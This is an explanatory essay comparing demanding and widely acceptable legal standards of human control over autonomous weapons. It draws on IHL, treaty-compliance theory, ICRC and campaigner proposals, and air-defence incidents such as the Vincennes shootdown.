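# Human control over autonomous weapons: demanding standards and standards that all forces can meet

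## What a standard of human control is, and what makes one realistic

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013 governments have argued over how much human control the law should require when armed forces use one. Human control means what people decide, know and can stop in the use of force, and a standard of human control is a rule that sets how much is required. A strict standard may protect more people, but the forces that matter most may refuse or break it, while a standard that everybody accepts may not change what any army does. Supporters of each kind of standard call theirs realistic, but they mean different things by the word.

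### The weapon and the controls on it

Operators of Israel's Harpy NG, for example, send a small aircraft with a warhead towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The aircraft can circle there for up to nine hours, and when its sensor picks up a radar's emissions, it dives on the source. The operators choose the area and the kind of target, but at launch they cannot know which radar the aircraft will hit or when.

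The legal argument is about that gap in knowledge, which even a simple weapon can produce. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that also promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how in a position paper first published in October 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of object. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and even a landmine counts under this definition. The definition excludes missiles that steer themselves to a target somebody has already picked and software that only helps people choose targets. States have never agreed on a definition. United Nations documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or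 LAWS, although the ICRC and several states think "lethal" is misleading because a weapon can do grave harm without killing.

People can still have considerable control over an autonomous weapon when nobody chooses the individual strike, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They can limit the weapon's task: the types of target, the area, the hours of operation, the size of the effects, and whether the weapon can be shut down or fails safely. They can also control the surroundings, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it is active. And they can supervise the weapon as it runs and intervene when something goes wrong. For example, the commander of a radar-hunting aircraft might confine it to a strip of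 empty desert for forty minutes instead of letting it roam for nine hours, and keep an operator on the radio link who can call it off.

Most of these decisions come before launch. Supervision and the power to stop the weapon come afterwards, and they are of little use unless the communications link works and the operator has the time and information to intervene. One kind of control can partly make up for another. A weapon that nobody can recall is less worrying over open sea for ten minutes than over a town for a day. So two rules may both require "human control" but have little else in common, because one limits the area where the weapon operates and the other requires a person at a screen.

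"Meaningful human control" is the more demanding of two competing formulas. The British campaign group Article 36 put it forward in 2013, and the ICRC and many states have since used it. The United Nations drafts of 2024 and 2025 instead contained "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the kind and timing of control depend on the situation. Neither phrase specifies how large the area of operation may be or how long the weapon may fly, and without such detail no one can say how strict a standard is.

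### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other, as states confirmed in 2019. Three duties matter most. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

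States disagree about whether these duties already require human control because they read the same treaties in two ways, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. On one reading, which could be called the effects reading, IHL regulates results, and a military may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, the judgement reading, IHL also requires people to make the evaluations themselves.

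The effects reading is attractive because distinction exists to keep civilians from being attacked, and a machine that never attacked one would have served that purpose, whatever its operator was thinking. The ICRC favours the judgement reading. It points out that treaty law addresses some precautions expressly to the people who plan or decide upon an attack, and it argues that the legal categories depend too much on circumstances to go into a target profile. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front is a lawful target only while they are using it. A similar truck nearby may be carrying a family away from the fighting, and a weapon cannot distinguish the two by shape or engine heat. An enemy submarine's sonar signature is a much more reliable indicator of a lawful target. Since the user cannot know what will trigger a strike, the ICRC concludes that commanders must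 assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active.

The truck example is a good argument against weapons that target vehicles in general. It is weaker as proof that the law requires human judgement for its own sake, because a defender of the effects reading can reply that a weapon that confuses trucks is unlawful for the harm it does to the family. The two readings disagree when a weapon performs well but its commander made no judgement about what it would strike. Defenders of the effects reading see no breach in that case, while those who think the law requires human judgement do.

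There is also disagreement about when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the whole legal assessment comes before launch, but it acknowledges that others define an attack differently. If the attack began only when the sensor found a match, no one would be in a position to make the assessment at that moment. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find that IHL gives no general answer on the type and degree of human involvement it requires. The eleven guiding principles that the states affirmed in 2019 don't give one either. One of them is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, but responsibility requires less than control, because a commander can answer for a strike that no one could have foreseen or stopped.

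A government that accepts the judgement reading can treat a new standard as a clearer statement of duties that already bind every party to a war, including states that never sign the new text. For a government that accepts the effects reading, the same text is a concession. Governments may therefore disagree about how much they would give up by accepting it.

States have held most of this debate within the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Weapons Convention), which has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, through separate protocols. Informal talks began there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) took them over in 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others want. The talks produced a formal wording on human control in 2026. That November, the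 parties' review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Fit, willingness and ability

A diplomat who calls a proposed standard unrealistic may mean that it does not fit the way armed forces fight. Suppose a rule requires a person to confirm every target. Staff planning to bomb a bridge next week can comply easily, but the crew of a ship with several missiles seconds away cannot. Whether a standard fits depends on speed, distance, numbers and communications, and it changes over time. The ICRC reports that forces now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. A standard based on those practices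 would fit most current use. But the ICRC also reports that militaries are investing in swarms and in weapons for a broader range of targets and situations, so the same standard may not fit in five years.

The complaint may instead be that states will not accept the standard. The evidence on this depends on what one counts. Midway through the review conference of November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject a few weeks earlier. But voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than ratifying a treaty does. Both figures also give a country with no autonomous weapons the same weight as the United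 States or Russia.

Diplomats from rich countries most easily forget the question of ability, which is whether every force could keep the standard if it tried. This includes poor armies and armed groups, the organised non-state parties to a conflict, which IHL binds even though they cannot join treaties of this kind. In a legal review, for example, a state checks, before it adopts a weapon, whether using it would be unlawful. A serious review of an autonomous weapon requires engineers, lawyers and a lot of test data. A force that buys commercial drones and alters them in a workshop may have none of these. That same force would lose some military opportunities under a rule against activating such weapons near towns, but it could follow the rule without a laboratory. Whether a poor force can comply therefore depends more on the kind of control a standard requires than on how strict the standard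 is.

A standard can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Large militaries might happily accept a duty to test weapons at length on instrumented ranges, since they already do so, but most of the world's forces would be unable to comply. Any force could comply with a flat prohibition on some class of weapon, but the states that own the weapon may be the least willing to sign. Drafters can fix poor fit by rewriting the rule, while unwillingness calls for bargaining or pressure, and inability calls for money and training. Negotiators therefore need to know why a standard is unrealistic before they can choose a remedy.

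A standard that writes down what armed forces already do easily passes all three tests, which is a reason to doubt that the tests are enough on their own.

### Does a broad treaty have to be a weak one?

The suspicion is well known in the study of treaties. By the early 1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states generally keep their international agreements, that punishment has little to do with it, and that most lapses come from vague texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply but disputed the lesson drawn from it. They compared the reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and fifteen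 in a district that made no cuts. She counts few wrong notes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the fact that orchestras choose easier pieces when they rehearse less.

States also choose which treaties to join, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that a treaty requires little. To judge this, one needs to know the treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They admit that any estimate of depth is crude, since nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty.

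Their formal argument about the temptation to cheat uses an example in which two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to equal reductions. As the agreed reduction grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from mutual restraint, so a deeper agreement needs a heavier penalty to prevent cheating. A reduction of 5 per cent survives if a cheat faces two rounds of retaliation. If retaliation never ends, the deepest reduction that survives is about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but for arms control the important result is the need for heavier penalties as agreements deepen.

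The historical evidence in the paper mostly points the same way. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and its successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Both were fairly easy to comply with. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was a fifth larger than announced. The exceptions are the nuclear and conventional arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which required deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount these because the Soviet system was collapsing and Moscow might have made similar cuts anyway. That may be right, but it makes the theory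 hard to refute, since one can explain away any deep treaty that held by saying that its members' wishes had changed.

By the same argument, if a rule requires commanders to keep "suitable" control over autonomous weapons but lets each state decide what is suitable, states could comply almost perfectly and change nothing. A rule that required substantial changes would need some penalty behind it, and states can be penalized only for breaches that others can see. Inspectors can weigh a cruiser, but film of a drone hitting a vehicle will often not show whether a person approved the target.

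Downs and colleagues suggest that states might agree to a more demanding treaty if they left reluctant governments out, but say they do not know whether states really have to choose between depth and membership. In later work the same three scholars favoured starting with a small membership. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from the usually unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose three states share a sea, and two are keen to clean it up but the third is not. If all three must meet a single pollution limit, the limit will be looser to suit the reluctant state. If each can have its own limit, the two keen states lose nothing by admitting the third on easy terms, because it never objected to strict limits on them.

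In Gilligan's model, a treaty with more members can also require larger cuts from them. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, making 6 in all. A treaty among the four brings the world total down to about 3.5. A treaty that includes the fifth brings it down to about 2.2, although the fifth state reduces its own emissions only from 2 to 1.34. The other members value this reduction, so the state that proposes the treaty can ask them for larger cuts in return.

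Two assumptions limit what this proves about weapons. First, in the model a refusal by any invited state blocks the treaty for that round, so no state can stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint. Real governments can decline to join. Gilligan concedes this limitation, and in the example the fifth state would be better off outside. Second, the model assumes that how much a state wants to pollute does not depend on how much its neighbours do. But a general staff that expects its enemy to use autonomous weapons freely has a reason to want the same freedom, and may refuse a strict obligation because the enemy has an easy one. Gilligan therefore shows that adding states to a treaty need not weaken its obligations, but leaves open how often it would do so among military rivals. Giving different states different obligations is at least practicable, since the Weapons Convention already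 lets its parties choose among protocols.

*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence on what attracts members, from more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations had fewer ratifications, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Financial or technical assistance raised participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures also tended to raise it. The finding on monitoring may not carry over to arms, because defence ministries have more to hide than environmental ministries and the sample contains only treaties that negotiators managed to conclude. The finding on assistance looks more transferable, because help with testing, training and legal review would directly address some forces' inability to meet a standard.

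### A sum with invented numbers

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to handle. Strictness is how much a rule demands, coverage is the share of the relevant forces it binds, and compliance is how far those forces obey it. Give each a value between 0 and 1, and let

protection = strictness × coverage × compliance.

All the values in the table are invented.

| Rule | Strictness | Coverage | Compliance | Protection |
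|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Mild | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.181 |
| Strict, with fewer members | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.144 |

The strict rule does slightly better, even though it covers only 0.3 of the relevant forces. The two rules break even when the strict one covers about a quarter of the forces, so the withdrawal of one large military power could reverse the result. With coverage at 0.3, the strict rule also falls behind if compliance drops below about 0.75. Anyone who compares the rules by compliance alone will make the school board member's mistake and always prefer the mild one.

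The same calculation can be applied to Gilligan's proposal. If the forces that would accept the strict rule take it, and a further 0.65 of all forces take the mild one, protection is 0.216 + (0.2 × 0.65 × 0.95), or about 0.34, well above what either rule achieves alone. The risk is that some forces that would otherwise have accepted the strict rule will choose the mild one instead. On these figures, more than three-quarters of them would have to do so before the two-level treaty did worse than the strict rule by itself.

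The formula treats its three factors as independent, but research on treaties suggests they are not. If Bernauer and colleagues' result holds for weapons, greater strictness tends to reduce coverage. It also gives members more reason to cheat. A negotiator who raises strictness from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore cannot assume that the other two factors will stay the same.

The sum also leaves out a treaty's influence on states that never join, which coverage does not include. Allies inside the treaty may refuse to take part in operations that break its rules, manufacturers may drop a product that many customers can no longer buy, and a government may be embarrassed to use a weapon that most others have renounced. A treaty can also make outsiders less restrained, if they see their rivals' restraint as an opportunity. For a strict treaty with few members, these effects could matter more than anything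 in the table.

The sum also leaves out change over time. A mild rule may be a first step toward a stricter one. States deepened their trade rules over several decades and, as Downs and colleagues observe, strengthened enforcement as they did so. But a mild rule may instead use up the political energy that a stricter one would need. Delay can also make a strict rule harder to adopt. The ICRC warns that patterns of development and use may become difficult to reverse, and a government that has bought the weapons and trained its forces around them has more to give up. The strict rule that could reach a coverage of 0.3 today might therefore reach only 0.2 in ten years.

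## The demanding proposals of campaigners and the Red Cross

Campaigners and the ICRC all want stricter rules than the large military powers have accepted, but some of their proposals would permit weapons that others forbid. The radar-hunting Harpy is a good test case. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it as fully autonomous and "fire and forget" (IAI 2025). Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it dives only on signals that match a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

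A crew could send a Harpy on a wide mission or a narrow one. In the wide mission, the Harpy flies for nine hours over a province with several towns, and the crew knows only that the province probably contains enemy radars. In the narrow mission, it flies for forty minutes over empty desert where the enemy has set up an air-defence battery, and an officer with a radio link can call it off.

### Time to think about every target

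The strictest conditions come from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics and other experts who campaign on military robots. In a statement to the first informal talks under the Weapons Convention, ICRAC (2014) named three minimum conditions for meaningful control. Whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and must be able to respond to any change since the attack was planned. Somebody must be actively engaged mentally in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack may harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

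The committee's chair, Sharkey, explains the reasoning behind these conditions in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. People can think quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and fast thinking is dangerous in an operator. It leads people to suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. An operator in a hurry may see people loading rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles, or see a man firing a gun and miss the wolf that is after his goats. A person at the controls therefore offers little protection without the time and attention to think slowly.

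Sharkey ranks five levels of control by this measure. At the best level, a person who knows the situation deliberates about a particular target. At the second, a computer offers several targets and a person chooses among them, which could be acceptable if the person weighs each one instead of taking the top of the list. Sharkey rejects the other three. At the third level, the computer picks a target and a person approves it, which many people would call human control. Sharkey's evidence against this arrangement is an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who worked this way became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. At the fourth level, the system attacks unless somebody vetoes the strike within a short time, and at the fifth, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

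The Harpy belongs to that lowest level, so these conditions forbid both missions. In the desert, the officer could abort the attack, but nobody would have thought about the particular radar before the dive began. To comply, an operator would have to examine and choose each radar, and the Harpy would then no longer be an autonomous weapon. The conditions therefore in effect ban autonomous weapons, though they appear to set a standard for using them.

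The committee's one exception is awkward. ICRAC says that automatic guns such as the Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells, may be acceptable in defence. Nobody has time to deliberate about a missile that is seconds away, so a Phalanx cannot meet the committee's own second condition. ICRAC deals with this by calling such guns less than fully autonomous, because they only repeat a small set of programmed actions. But a Harpy that matches signals against a fixed library does much the same. The committee's other grounds for the exception are better: the guns stay on their base or ship, a person watches them constantly, and few civilians are nearby. Those grounds concern where and how a force uses the weapon, and the ICRC built its own proposal on similar ones.

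### Control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" is a year older than the committee's conditions and much looser. It comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this legal if the system could apply the principles of IHL. Article 36 wanted the government to explain its promise. Somebody always sets some of a mission's parameters, so if that counts as human control, the promise does not rule out any weapon.

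Under the group's proposal, every individual attack must meet three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why any specific object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. "Adequate" information is a much easier standard to meet than the "full" awareness in the robot committee's conditions.

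A lot then depends on what counts as a single attack. Article 36 accepts that one attack may hit several objects, but says that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each call for timely thought. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) say that control must exist at the tactical level, where commanders make legal judgements about particular attacks. A general's order to destroy the air defences along a whole front would not be enough, and a weapon would not be allowed to move from one attack to the next unless a person ordered it to.

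Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how far apart the targets of a single attack may be, or how long it may last. They worry that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as one attack. If a nine-hour hunt across a province is one attack, then a single decision at the start covers all nine hours, and the law requires less human judgement than before, although no state has changed a treaty. They want a rule on human control partly to prevent this.

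A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so each aircraft can attack only once. On the narrow mission, the crew know the place, the kind of target and the probable effects, so Article 36's formula would probably allow them to launch. A strict reader could still object that they have no information about the specific radar, since they do not know which one the aircraft will find. Roff and Moyes also ask for a potential for timely intervention, but they would let another system or process intervene, so even the automatic break-off might count. The wide mission fails because the user must start the weapon while information about the surroundings is still relevant, and over a province with towns it will not stay relevant for nine hours.

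Campaigners later turned the formula into the outline of a treaty, which Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) sets out. States would accept a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war. This duty is meant to close loopholes that the drafters fail to foresee. States would also ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people. Further duties would ensure human control over all other systems that select targets by sensor. The outline also rests on a moral argument. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, argues that people should make decisions about the use of force because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles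 and past experience to a particular situation. On this view, more data would not easily give a machine the same ability.

### The Red Cross proposal: two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC's proposed rules depend less on how "meaningful" is defined, because they specify which weapons nobody may use and what other weapons may attack, where and for how long.

One proposed ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC, which compares using such a weapon to firing blind, has in mind software that keeps learning after activation and some swarms, whose members can interact in unplanned ways. The ban would not cover a Harpy with a fixed library of signals, but it would probably cover one that taught itself new signals in flight.

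The other ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. The ICRC proposes the ban because a person can gain legal protection within seconds, and sensors are bad at detecting the signs. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, or wave incoherently in pain. The ICRC adds that a force using such weapons in large numbers could leave no survivors, and IHL forbids conducting hostilities on that basis.

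Whether this ban covers a weapon depends on what triggers it. A weapon that homes in on a radar is not anti-personnel, even though the strike may kill the radar's crew. Still, the ICRC is stricter on weapons aimed at people than Article 36 was in 2013, because the ICRC would ban all autonomous attacks on people, while Article 36 asked for control over such attacks.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would permit attacks only on "military objectives by nature". Its argument begins with the legal definition of a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may do so by its location, a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about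 to cross it.

The danger with the requisitioned truck was that a sensor would mistake one vehicle for another. The ICRC's example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers adds the problem of time. Its use makes the bus a military objective while the soldiers are on board, but an hour later it may be back on its normal route and legally protected again. A pilot can check what the bus is doing and choose when to attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon must decide at activation, without knowing when the bus will come within range. That decision is reliable only if the target's legal status stays the same until the strike, and the bus's status may change. A more accurate sensor would help only if it could also determine who the passengers were and what the enemy was using the bus for.

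Tanks, warships and military radars are different because they contribute to military action more or less constantly, and few civilian objects resemble them. The ICRC therefore concludes that a user can judge them in advance, and that autonomous weapons should attack only targets of this kind. It claims only that the risk is lower for such targets. A radar may stand next to a clinic, and an attack on the radar could harm the patients. The ICRC therefore also proposes limiting the duration and area of the operation and the number of strikes, and allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It proposes no figures for these limits. It would also require that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible", and that the weapon be able to destroy or neutralise itself where that is not feasible.

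These rules allow the narrow mission. The ICRC lists military radars among objectives by nature. It also uses radar-hunting munitions as an example when it discusses proportionality, saying that an attacker who sends them against an air-defence system may weigh each strike's advantage in light of the attack as a whole. The wide mission breaks the rule about civilians. That rule would restrict an air force far more than the limit to objectives by nature, which excludes nothing the Harpy is built to hit. Armies put many of their radars near the cities and airfields they defend, and the rule about civilians would bar an attacker from sending a Harpy after those radars.

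Sari disputes the ICRC's premise that users can complete their legal assessment before launch. The duty to verify a target concerns the actual object under attack, so it continues until someone or something has identified that object. A Harpy's crew can decide beforehand that a certain model of radar is a lawful target, but the aircraft finds out whether a signal comes from one. If Sari is right, no user of any autonomous weapon can do what the ICRC demands, even with the weapons it would permit. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, and it could answer that matching a signal is one of them. The legal judgement that everything matching the weapon's library is a lawful target would then be complete at launch. This answer works well for radars but badly for buses, so the dispute leaves the case for limiting targets more or less intact.

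Earlier drafts in the expert group contained the limit to military objectives by nature. By July 2026 the draft report no longer included it, and the working paper called on states to restore it.

### The objection from ordinary weapons

By the robot committee's conditions, an artillery crew firing unguided shells at a crossroads twenty kilometres away lacks meaningful control, although armies have lawfully used such guns for generations. The crew cannot see the crossroads, a family car may drive into it during the minute or so that a shell is in the air, and nobody can call the shell back. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out that commanders have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area since the catapult, and that they could not recall a rock once it was thrown. They describe the committee's conditions as an idealised form of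 control, "divorced from the reality of warfare".

They conclude that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they use without controversy, including some that reduce civilian casualties. They also conclude that if even a thrown rock fails a definition, that definition cannot show what is new about autonomy. Any useful standard also has to cover a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and the automatic missile and rocket defences that at least 30 countries already owned in 2015.

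Horowitz and Scharre accept that human control can be a sham, as when a person presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon will do. But they prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to the committee's "full" awareness, and their own standard is less demanding than either group's. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. It also requires designers to build and test the weapon, and instructors to train its operators, so that they can control its use effectively. The standard may permit a weapon that nobody can recall. It would allow the narrow mission, and also the wide one if the crew knew enough to judge it lawful. Apart from testing and training, it adds little to what IHL already requires.

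The objection succeeds against the committee's conditions as they are worded. The committee could repair them by applying them only to weapons that choose their own targets. The artillery crew have selected the crossroads, even though they do not know who will be there a minute from now, whereas the Harpy's crew have not selected a radar. The conditions would then no longer rule out the gun or the rock, but the committee would have to defend them openly as a ban on autonomous weapons and explain why the ban does not cover the Phalanx.

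The objection barely applies to the ICRC's proposal. Its definition excludes weapons that strike a point someone has already chosen, so the artillery crew can keep operating under ordinary IHL. Most of its limits concern decisions that people make before launch, and it does not require constant supervision where that is not feasible. This also makes the limits easier for poorer forces to meet. An army without satellites or reliable radio links could restrict a Harpy to forty minutes over empty desert, but it could not give its commander full awareness of a distant target area.

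### Vague words and a legal floor

"Meaningful human control" has wide support even though the conditions for it are contested. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, finds that the phrase was popular because it left open what it required. Three governments could all support it even if one took it to require human approval of every action by the weapon, another was satisfied with a power of veto, and a third thought that writing the program was control enough.

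Crootof sees advantages in this vagueness. States agreed that everyone has a right to life while they disagreed about abortion and capital punishment. They prohibited weapons that are indiscriminate by nature while still arguing over whether that included self-disarming landmines. A vague rule can exclude the extreme cases at once, while practice gradually settles the rest. But each government may settle the rest in its own favour. One country could forbid the Harpy in its manual while another permits it under the same formula, so counting the states that support the formula reveals little about how much control they have accepted.

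Crootof does rule out any reading of the formula that would weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions in attack. Suppose a commander can destroy a target with either a precision-guided munition or a crewed bomber. The bomber keeps a person closer to the attack, but the guided munition may endanger fewer civilians and no aircrew. A standard that required the bomber would sacrifice people for the sake of control. Similarly, if the realistic alternative to a Harpy is to bomb every place where a radar might be, banning the Harpy could lead to civilian deaths.

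That is a sound limit where control and the safety of civilians conflict. Crootof also objects that the committee's conditions might expose troops to unnecessary risk, which is harder to accept as part of a minimum legal standard. Almost any restriction on weapons makes some soldiers less safe, so few weapons treaties would survive if extra danger to troops were enough to defeat a rule. States adopted the ban on anti-personnel mines, for example, even though it took away a means of protecting positions.

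Crootof is more convincing about accountability, which Article 36 made one of its three requirements. A trained and well-informed operator may launch a thoroughly tested weapon that unexpectedly destroys a school. She argues that international criminal law punishes only wilful violations, so it would punish nobody in this case, however meaningful the operator's control had been. She proposes a separate system of liability that would compensate the victims and make it easier to hold states responsible.

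### Whether new law must follow old practice

Horowitz and Scharre start from how armed forces already fight and look for a definition that fits. Campaigners need not accept that starting point, because states often make weapons law to change practice. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should shape the norm, and point out that control over existing weapons is already limited.

There are precedents for asking more than the general rules require. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them, as the ICRC's position paper notes. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a closer model. Its definition of the banned weapons excludes munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each one detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. States have thus already set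 a numerical limit on the sensor-guided charges one munition may carry. Both agreements restrict weapons that could sometimes be lawful under the general rules. Human Rights Watch adds the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used such a weapon in war. After the ban, surgeons continued to use lasers, and armed forces continued to use them against equipment.

These precedents support some of the proposals more than others. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers were a narrower class than autonomous weapons, and no army had come to rely on such lasers. The ICRC observes that the most successful bans came before the weapons reached the battlefield, and that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their rivals do. By that reasoning, the ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people has the best prospects, if states agree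 to it before many forces depend on them. The robot committee's conditions have the worst prospects, because they would take away radar-hunting weapons that several forces have owned for decades. The limit to objectives by nature would restrict most forces little today, since the ICRC reports that they already use autonomous weapons mainly against such targets, but it would restrict them more if they wanted to use the weapons against trucks.

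## Air defence crews and target approval in Gaza

Most proposals for human control rely on a person to act, such as by approving a target or stopping a weapon that has gone wrong. How much this protects anybody depends on what the person can see and how long they have. Armed forces have operated modern automatic air defences since about 1980, and the record of how people do this job includes airliners and friendly jets that crews shot down by mistake. People approving targets in Gaza had no incoming missile to hurry them, yet an Israeli intelligence officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target that a computer suggested.

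### What an air defence crew does

An air defence system consists of a radar, a command post and launchers or guns. When the radar picks up an object, the computer works out its course and speed. It compares these with stored profiles to classify the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. Many systems also send an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio query, which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen.

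*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the American army's Patriot missile system, which Hawley studied for more than 35 years, most recently as an army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's decision. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly jets and airliners also use.

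The crew may have very little time. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that many short-range systems protecting ships and bases take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. They give nine to ten seconds for the Russian S-400, which can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. These are the equipment's fastest response times, and a crew may watch a slow aircraft for several minutes. But against a fast missile, six seconds is enough time to notice a symbol and press a button, not to call another unit or look up a flight schedule. At that speed, as Bode and Watts point out, a duty to approve each shot amounts to little more than a right to veto it.

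### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had never used its new combat system, Aegis, in battle before. Fourteen months earlier, the captain of another American warship, the Stark, had decided not to fire on an Iraqi jet, which then attacked the ship and killed 37 sailors. The navy had since given its commanders more freedom to shoot.

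Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and the crew of the Vincennes mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming towards them. They sent radio warnings and treated the lack of an answer as a sign of hostile intent, although the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. They also told the captain that the aircraft was descending, when the Aegis display showed it climbing.

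A change of track number may explain the mistake. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically replaced it with 4131, and 4474 went to an American jet landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have read the jet's altitude instead of the airliner's. The officer who should have checked the reading did not.

According to Bode and Watts, four minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, received the same radar data, and its captain concluded that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress had probably contributed significantly to the crew's errors. The navy then spent seven years on research that led to changes in the displays.

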